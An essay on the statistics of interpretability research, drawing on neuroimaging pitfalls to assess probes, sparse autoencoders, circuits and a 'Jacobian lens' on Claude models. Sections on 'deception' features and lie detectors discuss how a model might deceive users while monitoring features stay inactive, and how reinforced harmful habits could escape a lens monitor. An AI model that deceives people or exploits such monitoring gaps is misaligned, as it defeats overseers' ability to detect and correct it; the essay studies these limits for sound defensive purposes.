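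A probe on the same random network also predicted the sentiment of sentences it had not seen, with better accuracy than guessing. To deal with results like this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test that replaces guessing with a null model. The researcher applies the method to the real network and records a score, such as the accuracy of a probe. Then the researcher re-randomises the network B times, applies the same method to each version, and computes

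p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The added 1s count the real network among the draws, so p can never be zero. If 7 out of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. The smallest possible p with 100 random networks is about 0.01, and 20 are enough to get just below 0.05. The paper tried this test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time.

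The first experiment repeated the sentiment task with 1,000 sentences. Probes on the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer. The test didn't distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer, though the later layers showed a rising trend. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because averaging over a sentence discards most of the word order, which may be where a trained network would have the advantage.

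The second used parts of speech, such as noun or verb. Probes again did well at all layers, but only the middle layers of the trained network beat the random ones, and by much less than they beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers representing individual words at the network's input, and remains after passing through random layers.

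The third experiment revisited an earlier claim that language models form an internal map of the world. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. They measured success by R², the share of variation in the coordinates that a probe explains. Using the embeddings alone, before any layer had processed them, R² was already about 0.45. The null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them, and its R² at the last layer was about 0.38. The trained network's final layers did better, by a statistically clear margin. The trained layers therefore seem to add something to the map, but a researcher who compared the probe only with guessing would have credited them with a lot of information that was already in the embeddings.

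The results make more sense if we think of a random network as a kind of cipher. It turns the word "awful" into a meaningless list of numbers, but it does so consistently. A probe that sees enough labelled reviews can learn that numbers like these tend to go with bad reviews. The numbers contain this information because it was in the reviews and the network did not destroy it.

The salmon's cluster was an accident of noise, and a second scan would most likely have put it somewhere else or nowhere. Stricter thresholds and more data remove such accidents. The random network's lead over guessing is real, however, so more data only makes it more certain. The mistake is using chance as the baseline for a claim about what the network has learned. Beating chance shows that the information is present in the network's activations. To support the claim that the network has learned to compute that information,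 a researcher must show that the trained network does better than a suitable null model.

The suitable null model depends on the claim. Training played no part in the sentiment probe's success on the fully random BERT. Pythia's embeddings were trained, so the 0.45 does reflect something the model learned about places, but it isn't evidence that the later layers computed anything.

### Features that language models can explain

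Sparse autoencoders raise the same issue, because researchers often judge them by whether their features make sense. There are tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually leave the judging to a language model. The model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short explanation of it. Then it receives new passages with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether those words activate the feature. A feature gets a high score if its explanation leads to accurate judgments.

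Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters. They used both the trained models and several random versions, some of which kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word's embedding, so the same word had a different embedding each time it appeared.

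In the largest model, features from the random versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. The control scored close to chance, even though it was the only altered version that kept all of its trained weights. High scores seem to depend much more on words having a consistent identity at the input than on the network having learned anything.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words each feature responds to, which revealed a difference that the scores did not show. In the random networks, most features at every depth responded strongly to only one word or a few. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to more words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A feature that responds only to "Dallas" is very easy to explain, so it does well in a test of explanations. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still find things in trained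 networks that random ones lack, but they argue that a high average score does not show this.

Some earlier results had suggested otherwise. In 2023, Anthropic researchers reported that such scores separated trained from random one-layer networks. Heap's team found the same for their smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. Another group had found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language is a special case, because rare words already correspond to distinct concepts before any network processes them. They also ran small simulations in which random networks preserved this kind of sparse structure and possibly strengthened it, but they leave open which effect explains their main result.

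Another test is to keep the trained network and randomise the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly with Google's Gemma-2-2B. In one version, they fixed the dictionary of directions at random and trained only the part that controls when each direction is used. In another, they fixed that part and trained the dictionary. In a third, they let the directions move, but only within a set distance of their random starting points.

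These handicapped SAEs came surprisingly close to normal ones. They scored 0.87 against the normal SAEs' 0.90 on the explanation test, and 0.69 against 0.72 when the researchers used single features as probes. On a test of whether changing features can edit specific facts in the model's output, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. The last result is awkward because researchers usually answer doubts about labels by pointing to interventions. A successful edit shows that changing the feature values affects the output, but apparently such edits can also work with an SAE whose features are partly random.

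The word "random" slightly overstates the critics' case. Directions in the third version could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves room for a good deal of learning in a space with more than 2,000 dimensions. All three versions also trained everything that the researchers had not fixed. Still, the experiment shows that a normal SAE's scores are weak evidence that it has found the directions the model uses.

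To test that directly, Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four leading types of SAE each explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. This is worrying for anyone hoping to scan a model for hidden deception, because a feature for deception might well be rare. However, real models may not resemble the artificial data.

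### Circuits against random circuits

Circuits do rather better on this kind of test. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined six circuits from earlier research. Two came from artificial models that researchers had built to contain a known mechanism. The other four came from small trained models, including GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. One of these four circuits completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Another picks "Mary" to complete "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to".

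The team began with three strict tests. The circuit alone should perform as well as the whole model, the model without the circuit should retain no information about the task, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary connections. For the third test, they checked connections one by one and applied a Bonferroni correction, as an fMRI researcher might for voxels. The two built-in circuits passed all three tests. A circuit that continues repeated sequences passed the second and third, and one that completes the documentation of computer code passed only the third. The circuits for years and for names failed all three.

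Shi and colleagues then made a less strict comparison, with 100 random circuits drawn from the same trained model. The circuits for years and names reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model. The other two did better than random circuits that contained 30 per cent of it. For all four, removing the circuit also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections from the rest of the model. They conclude that the published circuits are "far from being random subnetworks".

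However, the measure of damage is also flawed. A researcher who removes a connection has to replace its value, often with the value from a similar sentence with a few words changed. When the team did this, removing the entire model appeared to do less harm than removing only the circuit for years or the one for names. This result disappeared when the team used zeros instead.

So these circuits are not false positives like the dead salmon, but their diagrams include connections that matter little. The team could delete about half of the connections in the circuit for years, and about a fifth of those in the circuit for names, with little effect on how well the circuits matched the model. Quite different circuits may also pass the same test, so beating random circuits doesn't mean that a circuit is the only one that fits.

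## Reverse inference: from an active region or feature to a mental state

A brain activation can pass every statistical correction and still not indicate the mental state a researcher infers from it. In 2007, a team that had scanned American voters reported that people with an unfavourable view of the politician John Edwards responded to his picture with disgust. The evidence was increased activity in the insula, "a brain area associated with negative emotions". Poldrack quotes this claim alongside similar ones about other candidates in slides titled *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data*. The insula may well have been more active, but the disgust was a guess based on earlier studies of other people. Someone who concludes that a model is deceiving them because a "deception" feature is active in its neural network is making the same kind of guess.

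### Why the inference is invalid

In *forward inference*, a researcher starts from a mental process and asks which brain regions become active. Ordinary experiments support this well, because the researcher chooses the task. *Reverse inference* goes from the active region back to the process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, described an "epidemic" of it in fMRI articles and admitted that he did it too. The argument usually runs like this:

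1. In this study, region Z was active during task A.
2. In other studies, region Z was active when people engaged in process X.
3. Therefore, people doing task A were engaged in process X.

Logicians call this inference affirming the consequent. Even if fear always activates region Z, activity in region Z need not mean fear, because something else may activate it too. *On Fallacies in Neuroscience* gives the sound of a child laughing as an example. The conclusion would follow only if region Z were active during fear and at no other time.

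Few regions come close to that. Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, list studies that found activity in the front of the insula during pain, awareness of the body's internal state, error monitoring, sustained attention and the processing of speech sounds. Any of these could be happening while someone looks at a politician they dislike.

### Broca's area in numbers

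An invalid argument can still provide some evidence. To work out how much, Poldrack used Bayes' theorem:

P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) P(X) / [P(Z | X) P(X) + P(Z | not X) P(not X)]

P(X | Z) is the probability that process X is going on given that region Z is active, which is what the researcher wants to know. P(X) is the *prior*, the probability the researcher would give X before looking at the scan. P(Z | X) is how often the region is active when people engage in X, and P(Z | not X) is how often it is active when they don't. Dividing P(Z | X) by P(Z | not X) gives the Bayes factor, a measure of the region's selectivity.

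Poldrack applied the formula to Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that neuroscientists have long associated with language. BrainMap, a database of published results, contained 3,222 experimental comparisons in September 2005. He drew a cube 20 millimetres wide around a point in Broca's area and counted how many of the comparisons had found activity inside it.

| | Language | Not language |
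|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The region was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons, or about 19 per cent, and in 199 of 2,353 others, or about 8.5 per cent. If language and no language seem equally likely beforehand, the formula gives

P(language | active) = (0.19 × 0.5) / (0.19 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

The odds have risen from even to about 2.3 to 1, which is a Bayes factor of about 2.3. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. The result is even more disappointing because Broca's area and language should have been a favourable case, as *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014) points out.

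The answer also depends heavily on the prior of 50 per cent, which Poldrack chose only as an example. Language comparisons made up just 27 per cent of the database. Of the 365 comparisons in which the region was active, 166 (45 per cent) involved language. With a prior of 10 per cent, activation raises the probability of language to only 20 per cent. Poldrack expected priors to be fairly low in practice, because researchers mostly use reverse inference for processes that their task did not directly manipulate.

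A smaller region gave better evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. All these figures are rough because BrainMap covered only part of the literature and sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "attention".

### What the defenders of reverse inference say

Poldrack sees reverse inference as an imperfect tool for finding ideas worth testing, and he never wanted researchers to give it up. In *Is reverse inference a fallacy?* (2013), he complained that peer reviewers had started to write of the "reverse inference fallacy", a phrase he said he would never use in a review. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, similarly distinguish weak reverse inference, which suggests a hypothesis for further study, from strong reverse inference, which treats the hypothesis as justified.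 They compare the reasoning to a doctor inferring strep throat from a fever and white spots on the tonsils. The doctor can still order a throat swab, just as a neuroscientist can look for other evidence.

Poldrack's example of good practice was a study by Joshua Greene and colleagues in which people considered moral dilemmas in the scanner. The researchers inferred from the active regions that some dilemmas engaged emotion more than others, and then found that response times fitted the same account. The response times should lend the inference some support, but *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) still objects to Greene's use of the scans because the regions involved take part in many processes.

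Florian Hutzler defended reverse inference more formally, arguing that the probabilities should be calculated within a particular task, since a region that responds to many things in general may respond to only one of them during a task such as reading. Poldrack accepted the analysis but objected that researchers rarely have earlier data from the same task, and almost always use reverse inference when they don't know what to expect.

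The philosopher Edouard Machery proposed dropping the priors and comparing specific hypotheses. Suppose a region is active in 60 per cent of language tasks, 10 per cent of music tasks and 60 per cent of arithmetic tasks. If a person must have been doing either a language task or a music task, activity in the region favours language by six to one. This result is useful when the experiment has narrowed the options to two, but not when the person might have been doing arithmetic, which the researcher may not have considered.

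A dispute over pain shows how such comparisons can go wrong. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger argued that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region active in many kinds of task, is selective for pain. They relied on Neurosynth, a database that automatically collects brain coordinates and key terms from thousands of papers. For this region, pain scored higher than three rival explanations and every other term in the database. Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, replied in several blog posts, maintaining in *Still not selective* that nothing about Neurosynth supported their major conclusions. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, one of his objections was that the pair had compared z-scores, which measure how strong the evidence for an association is, not how strong the association is. Another was that pain appears in only 3.5 per cent of the studies and memory in 16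 per cent. Neurosynth gives every term a prior of 0.5, which hides such differences.

Poldrack's own remedy, in *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data: From reverse inference to large-scale decoding* (2011), was to use far more data. Decoding means training a classifier to predict what a person is doing from a whole pattern of brain activity. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe a classifier trained on some people's scans that could then identify which of eight tasks other people were doing, with more than 80 per cent accuracy. With 26 task comparisons to choose from, accuracy was still over 50 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for guessing.

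This is better than guessing from one active region, though the classifier always chose from a fixed list. Poldrack and Yarkoni wrote that reading mental states without such a list was still "more in the realm of fiction than of science". *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* (2017) found little evidence that classifiers trained on narrow sets of tasks would work at new sites, with new experimental designs or on other groups of people. The old warning against inferring a mental state from an active region is still standard advice. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* (2025), a guide to another brain-imaging method, tells researchers not to infer fear from an active amygdala, since learning, surprise and attention activate it too.

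### How a feature gets its label

Like the "Texas" label in the Dallas example, a "deception" label usually sums up the passages on which the feature is most active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, follow common practice by collecting 15 examples for each feature. Ten are the strongest, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger ones. *SPARC* (2025) turns the same idea into a number for features in image models. It takes the images that activate a feature most and calculates what share of them have the most common label. In probability terms, this is an estimate of

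P(concept | feature strongly active)

In brain imaging, researchers knew how often a region responded to a process and wrongly treated that as the probability of the process given the response. A feature's label is already inferred in the direction researchers want, from activity to concept. But the label is based only on strong activity, so it gives little idea of what weak activity means or how often the concept is present while the feature is inactive.

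Invented numbers show how big the difference can be. Suppose that 10,000 out of a million passages are about deception, and a feature behaves as follows:

| | About deception | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly active | 95 | 5 |
| Weakly active | 1,905 | 3,995 |
| Inactive | 8,000 | 986,000 |

The feature is active on 6,000 passages, and its *precision*, the share of these that are about deception, is only a third. Its *recall*, the share of deception passages on which it is active, is 20 per cent. A person who reads the 100 strongest passages will reasonably label the feature "deception", because 95 of them are about deception. The feature is about 50 times as likely to be active on a passage about deception as on any other, a far better ratio than the 2.3 for Broca's area. Its precision is low despite this ratio because deception is rare in this collection.

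A feature's label gives no estimate of its recall, which matters most when a scan finds nothing. Tian and colleagues describe one way features come to miss cases. When an SAE has both a general feature and a more specific one, training for sparsity can make the general feature stay inactive whenever the specific one is active. A "math" feature may then miss passages about algebra, and a "deception" feature might similarly miss tax fraud.

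### How researchers score labels

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the formula for the usual explanation score:

score = (1/M) × Σ 1[ŷ = y]

M is the number of new passages, y is 1 if the feature is active on a passage and 0 if not, and ŷ is what a language model predicts from the feature's description. The sum counts the correct predictions. A score of 0.9 means 90% of the predictions were correct, but the errors could be false positives, false negatives, or a mixture.

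The score also depends on which passages go into the test. If the inactive passages are random, a vague description can score well. Someone told that a feature means "deception" can easily rule out a recipe or a football report, even if the feature responds only to forged documents. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder cases, in which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Its descriptions draw on the ten strongest examples and on others ranging from weak to strong activity.

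*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) goes further in covering weak activity. It sorts documents into bands, from inactive to most active, and has a language model write the description from examples in every band. A model then uses the description to predict the band of each of 50 documents. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true rankings, so a description that fits only the strongest examples should score poorly.

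Other tests are comparative, like Machery's version of reverse inference, and have the same weakness. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a model sees the images that a feature responds to and must pick that feature's description from five, four of which belong to other features chosen at random. The model can pick the right description even if it fits the images poorly, as long as the other four fit worse.

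### What the measurements found

Tian and colleagues measured something close to recall. They gave a language model passages that activate a feature, asked it to write ten new ones with the same properties, and checked how many of these activated the feature. They used no written descriptions of the feature, so a bad label could not explain a low result.

They tried this on an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most of the features they tested did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Blinded raters rated 79 per cent of the passages that didn't activate the feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83 per cent of the passages that did. So most of the passages that didn't activate the feature were valid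 examples that should have.

Only six per cent of well-labelled features failed, but the test was lenient. The team started with 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that were too rare or that stopped responding when the passage was shortened. The new passages also closely resembled the old ones, so a "harmful request" feature could pass even if it responded only to the kind of harmful request in its top examples.

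The automatic descriptions were less reliable than the features. In early trials, giving the language model a description along with the examples made its new passages *less* likely to activate the feature. The team attributed this to descriptions that were too general.

Researchers can check labels more directly when they already know the right answer, as they do with proteins. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this for a model that predicts protein structure. Its feature descriptions usually name a type of amino acid and then a context, such as a site that binds zinc. Five of the descriptions failed on the context when checked against databases, although two of those failures rested on too few examples to be clear. The automated judge seemed to detect mainly the type of amino acid. Of 111 features imprecise about the type, it rated only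 one as interpretable. A "deception" label could similarly be right about the topic while the context (who is deceiving whom) is unsupported.

A smaller cube made Poldrack's inference stronger. A larger dictionary with narrower features similarly helps in one respect, since features in larger SAEs tend to get better interpretability scores, but Tian and colleagues found that average recall falls as SAEs grow. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, report a related problem in image models. They made pairs of artificial images that differ in exactly one attribute and checked whether the matching feature changed. The match could get worse in larger dictionaries, and moderate sizes did best.

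### Three readings of a "deception" feature

Suppose a "deception" feature with perfect precision and recall becomes active while a chatbot is answering a question. Someone could still take this to mean any of three things:

1. The model represents the concept. It may be summarising a fraud trial.
2. The model is applying the concept to itself. It represents its own answer as deceptive, perhaps only because the user has just accused it of lying.
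3. The model is in that state. It is in fact misleading the user.

Deceiving someone and thinking about deception can each occur without the other. A con artist in the middle of a swindle may be thinking about the victim's bank account rather than about deceiving anyone, and a model could likewise deceive someone while its "deception" feature is inactive. An honest model might also wrongly classify its own answer as a lie.

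The usual labelling process supports only the claim that the model represents the concept. Tian and colleagues, for example, took their passages from OpenWebText and the Pile, which are large collections of existing text. Articles and stories about liars can show that a feature responds to the topic of lying, but not how often it is active when the model itself lies, which is the P(Z | X) in the formula.

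For deception, researchers can at least try to measure this. They could have a model answer honestly about fraud and dishonestly about the weather. A feature that tracks the topic should be active during the fraud answers, and one that tracks the model's own dishonesty should be active during the weather answers. They would also need to have the model respond honestly to the accusation "you are lying", to see whether the feature tracks what the model is doing or what the user has said about it. Without such controls, even good results are hard to interpret. The lie detectors in *Did You Lie?* worked much better on models prompted to lie than on models trained to lie. They may have been responding partly to the instruction to lie, though other explanations are possible.

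### Emotions

People often cite interventions to argue that a model is in an emotional state rather than only representing the emotion. *Is AI Sentient?*, a long post by mvaleadvocate arguing that advanced language models have feelings, points out that researchers can find an emotion pattern inside a model, change it and watch the model's choices change. The post calls this the difference between "typing an emotion word and being in an emotional state".

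An experiment like that shows that the pattern affects the output. But strengthening a model's "fear" feature would change what it writes whether the model is afraid, represents fear in order to write a frightened character, or applies the word "afraid" to itself because its training text contains many stories about frightened robots. So we can't tell from the change which reading is right.

Neuroscientists ran into the same difficulty with face-selective neurons. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recall that stimulating or disabling these neurons showed that they contribute to seeing faces, but not what they compute. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state what they think a component does, then work out what else should change, and what should stay the same, if they are right. For a "fear" feature, researchers could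 test whether it affects how the model treats risks to itself in tasks that don't mention fear, and whether it leaves the model's descriptions of other people's fear unchanged.

The post has a better argument than the one about changing a single pattern. It says that animal researchers ask whether good and bad states affect what an animal notices, remembers, learns, chooses and avoids. If one internal state affected all of these in a model, across many situations, there would be a fair case for calling it a functional equivalent of fear, though that would not settle whether the model feels anything.

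### Introspection and consciousness

In July 2026, Anthropic announced research on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a post called "A Global Workspace in Language Models". The name comes from a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when it is broadcast widely across the brain. According to The Indian Express' *AI ‘thinking’ words it never says* (2026), Anthropic found a small set of internal patterns that play a special role in the model's processing and work roughly like a working memory. Each pattern corresponds to a word. When a pattern is active, the model represents that word internally but doesn't necessarily output it.

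That is a careful claim about representation. An experiment reported by Mint shows how tempting it is to claim more. Researchers asked the model to count to five and "introspect deeply" at the same time, and watched its internal layers while it wrote only the numbers. If words about minds and inner experience became active during such a task, that would not be evidence of introspection, because the prompt contains the word "introspect" and a model that merely represented what it had read would probably activate the same words. To show introspection, researchers would have to establish that the patterns track some fact about the model's own processing, and that they change when that fact changes and the prompt stays the same.

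Experts disagree about what this means for consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The Indian Express that computers that combine human neurons with silicon may do more to raise the prospect of consciousness, because they are more like real brains. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has consistently said that chatbots have subjective experience.

Poldrack's formula shows why a scan is unlikely to settle their disagreement. He could count how often Broca's area was active with and without language because the experimenters had set the tasks. For deception, researchers can build test cases in which they know whether the model is misleading someone. But nobody has one set of AI systems known to be conscious and another known not to be, so nobody can count how often a pattern appears in each. Researchers can instead use a theory such as the global workspace to predict which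 patterns a conscious system should have, but then the conclusion is only as strong as the theory. Someone who rejects the theory has little reason to change their mind when the pattern turns up.

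## Information that can be read out and information the system uses

Even if a pattern in a brain or a network tracks the property it is named after, the system may not use the pattern. A mechanic can estimate an engine's speed from its noise, but the engine doesn't use the noise to run, and the car would drive much as before with a better silencer.

A property is *decodable* if an outside observer can predict it from a system's internal signals. The system *uses* a signal if its own behaviour depends on it, so that changing the signal and nothing else would change what the system does. In the notation of causal inference, do(S = s) means that somebody sets the signal S to the value s:

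Decodable: P(property | S = s) varies with s

Used: P(behaviour | do(S = s)) varies with s

A researcher can show that a property is decodable just by recording the system's activity, but normally has to change the signal to show that the system uses it.

### What a decoder shows about a brain

*Decoding the Brain* (2019), by the philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein, argues against what it calls the "decoder's dictum", the inference that a brain region represents any information a classifier can decode from its activity. For example, a classifier may be able to tell from the fMRI signal in one region whether a volunteer was looking at a face or a house, but this doesn't establish that the region "represents" the difference. The classifier can combine voxels in whatever way separates the two sets of scans, while the rest of the brain may be unable to read the same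 pattern, or may never do so.

*Mental state decoders* (2024), an opinion article in a cognitive science journal, goes further and argues that fMRI decoders are not informative about how the brain works, because they cannot separate neural mechanisms from *epiphenomena*, by-products that accompany a mechanism without contributing to it. This objection applies especially to fMRI because the scanner measures blood oxygen, itself a by-product of neural activity. Even a perfect decoder would not show whether other neurons use the activity behind the blood response.

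The article also argues that decoders probably cannot be used for real-world decisions, for logical and ethical reasons, and that scientists should spend their time and money elsewhere. That seems too harsh, because a successful decoder shows that information reaches a region, which is a reasonable clue about where to look next. The objection is serious for someone who wants to know how the brain does the task or what would happen if the signal changed, but it matters less for prediction, because by-products can predict very well.

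Neuroscientists can investigate whether the brain uses a piece of information by studying people with brain damage or by stimulating a patch of cortex. But they can't replace the pattern for "face" in a healthy volunteer's brain with the pattern for "house" and leave everything else unchanged.

### Probes and the information a network doesn't need

Researchers who studied language models with probes faced the same objection. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues showed that networks can encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. In artificial tests, probes could even recover properties that the researchers had added to the data as random noise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this work to argue that probes detect what a network encodes rather than what it uses. It classes confusing the two as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim,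 which more data will not fix.

One response was *amnesic probing*, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues also published in 2021. They removed the information a probe relied on from the network's activations, then measured whether the network performed worse at its own task. They found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property was a poor guide to how much the network needed it. Comparing a probe with one on a random network, as in the sentiment experiments, instead tests whether training put the information there. A trained network can acquire information that it doesn't use in a particular task.

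### Hidden reasoning that can be deleted

A more recent case concerns *latent reasoning models*. An ordinary reasoning model writes its intermediate steps as text before it answers. A latent reasoning model instead feeds a list of its activations back into itself as the next input, several times, before it writes an answer. Researchers call each list a latent thought. Nobody can read these lists directly, so several teams tried to decode them, and the results looked a lot like reasoning.

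In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) tested two such findings on small models built from GPT-2. The first came from a model called Coconut, which solves puzzles by following links from one item to another. After one latent thought, the decoded probabilities were higher for items one link away. After two, they were higher for items two links away, increasingly those on the correct path. This resembles breadth-first search, an algorithm that checks all the nearest options before moving further out.

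The team then trained a control model on the same sequence of lessons but replaced the latent thoughts with fixed filler tokens, so nothing was fed back. This model showed the same search-like pattern. In a third model, which kept the feedback but had its lessons partly shuffled, the pattern reversed. The pattern therefore can't be evidence that the feedback loop carries out a search.

The other finding came from CODI, a model whose latent thoughts seemed to hold the intermediate results of arithmetic problems. Here too, the filler-token model yielded more matches with the correct intermediate results overall than CODI.

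Aswal and colleagues next deleted the latent thoughts, or the filler tokens, and measured how many problems each model still got right.

| Model | Link puzzles: intact → deleted | Arithmetic: intact → deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Filler tokens | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |
| Coconut, shuffled lessons | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |

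Deleting Coconut's thoughts made almost no difference on the link puzzles, where the thoughts had looked much like a search, but the same design depended heavily on them for arithmetic. The shuffled version did better at arithmetic without its thoughts, which is hard to explain if the thoughts simply serve as a scratchpad.

Deletion has a weakness of its own, because a network may have redundant pathways that take over when one is gone. The team therefore also ran each model on a different problem, restored the latent thoughts from the original problem, and measured how far the original answer came back:

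recovery = 1 − (distance from the original output after restoring) / (distance before restoring)

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On the link puzzles, recovery from the thoughts was 0. On arithmetic, restoring all the thoughts together recovered more of the original answer than restoring the prompt did, in both Coconut models and in CODI. These are small models with only six latent thoughts, and larger ones may behave differently.

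Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, are more hopeful. They also found that latent reasoning was almost always unnecessary on logic problems, but when a model did need it, they could decode the correct chain of steps in 65 to 93 per cent of the cases it got right. In those cases, the information researchers can read may overlap quite well with the information the model uses. Researchers would still need a control like the filler-token model before attributing the match with the correct steps to the feedback loop.

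### Swapping a spider for an ant

Interpretability researchers have a strong reply to the decoder critique because they can intervene in the network. The most extensive recent example is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic announced in July 2026. It combines a new way of reading network activations with a way of rewriting them.

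The reading tool is the *Jacobian lens*. If someone nudges the activations h at layer ℓ, the activations at the final layer shift as well, both at that word and at later ones. The researchers calculated these shifts on 1,000 texts and averaged them into a single table of numbers for each layer:

J = average of (change in final-layer activations / change in activations at layer ℓ)

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

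W is the model's table for turning final-layer activations into words, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later. Averaging matters because in any single text, a small change to the activations might affect the output for reasons specific to that text. Each word in the vocabulary also has its own direction, called a lens vector.

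One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered "8", and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped how strongly the activations pointed along the "spider" and "ant" vectors at every word of the prompt, and left the rest of the activations unchanged, the model answered "6".

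A decoder could have found "spider" without showing that anything depended on it. The swap shows that changing this component changes the answer as one would expect if the model looked up the number of legs for whichever animal the component represents. The Dallas study had already used a similar method to change an answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the controls are the more important advance.

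The most obvious worry is that the "spider" vector might contain a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6", so that swapping them inserts the answer directly. To test this, the team compared it with swapping the answers themselves. If the worry were correct, both swaps should work at the same depth, but swapping the intermediate word typically took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model's layers.

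In a larger test, the researchers used 50 two-step questions and chose the replacement at random from the same category. The swap made the expected new answer the top one in 70 per cent of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and on the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent on the smaller Haiku 4.5. That is far more often than chance would explain, but many swaps still failed. In a related test, failures occurred mostly where the original word was already weak in the lens.

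The team also built a more conventional probe for each intermediate concept and split it into a part made up of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. Swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers held the lens part at its original values while swapping the remainder, the success rate fell to 6 per cent. Most of what the probe picked up was therefore information the model hardly used to answer this kind of question.

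### The same word, used and unused

Another experiment, on a single model, separates information that can be decoded from information the model uses. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish with four kinds of task: name the language, answer a question that depends on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switches language partway through. The lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in all four. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French".

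After the swap, the model answered "French" when asked for the language, and "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked for an author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the first two kinds of task almost every time and had little effect on the others.

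During the continuation task, the lens shows "Spanish" while the model writes Spanish, but the signal behind that readout does not cause the model to write in Spanish. A person monitoring the lens would naturally assume that it does, because the readout is accurate. The same signal does drive the answer when the question changes, so a claim that a model uses a signal is incomplete unless it specifies the task.

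The model can also use information that the lens does not show. When it continues text with fixed-width lines, it has to track the line's length, and it breaks lines in about the right place. The lens showed no numbers during this task. They appeared only when the researchers asked for the count or for something that depended on it. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens could help flag suspicious transcripts, but they do not claim that watching it is sufficient for safety, because a harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough might run without appearing there.

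### What the workspace comparison adds

The comparison with the brain's global workspace did suggest useful experiments. If lens vectors work like a broadcast, the model should be able to use the same vector for many tasks. The researchers swapped the "France" vector for the "China" vector on questions about the capital, the language and the continent, and the answers changed to match. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 at double strength.

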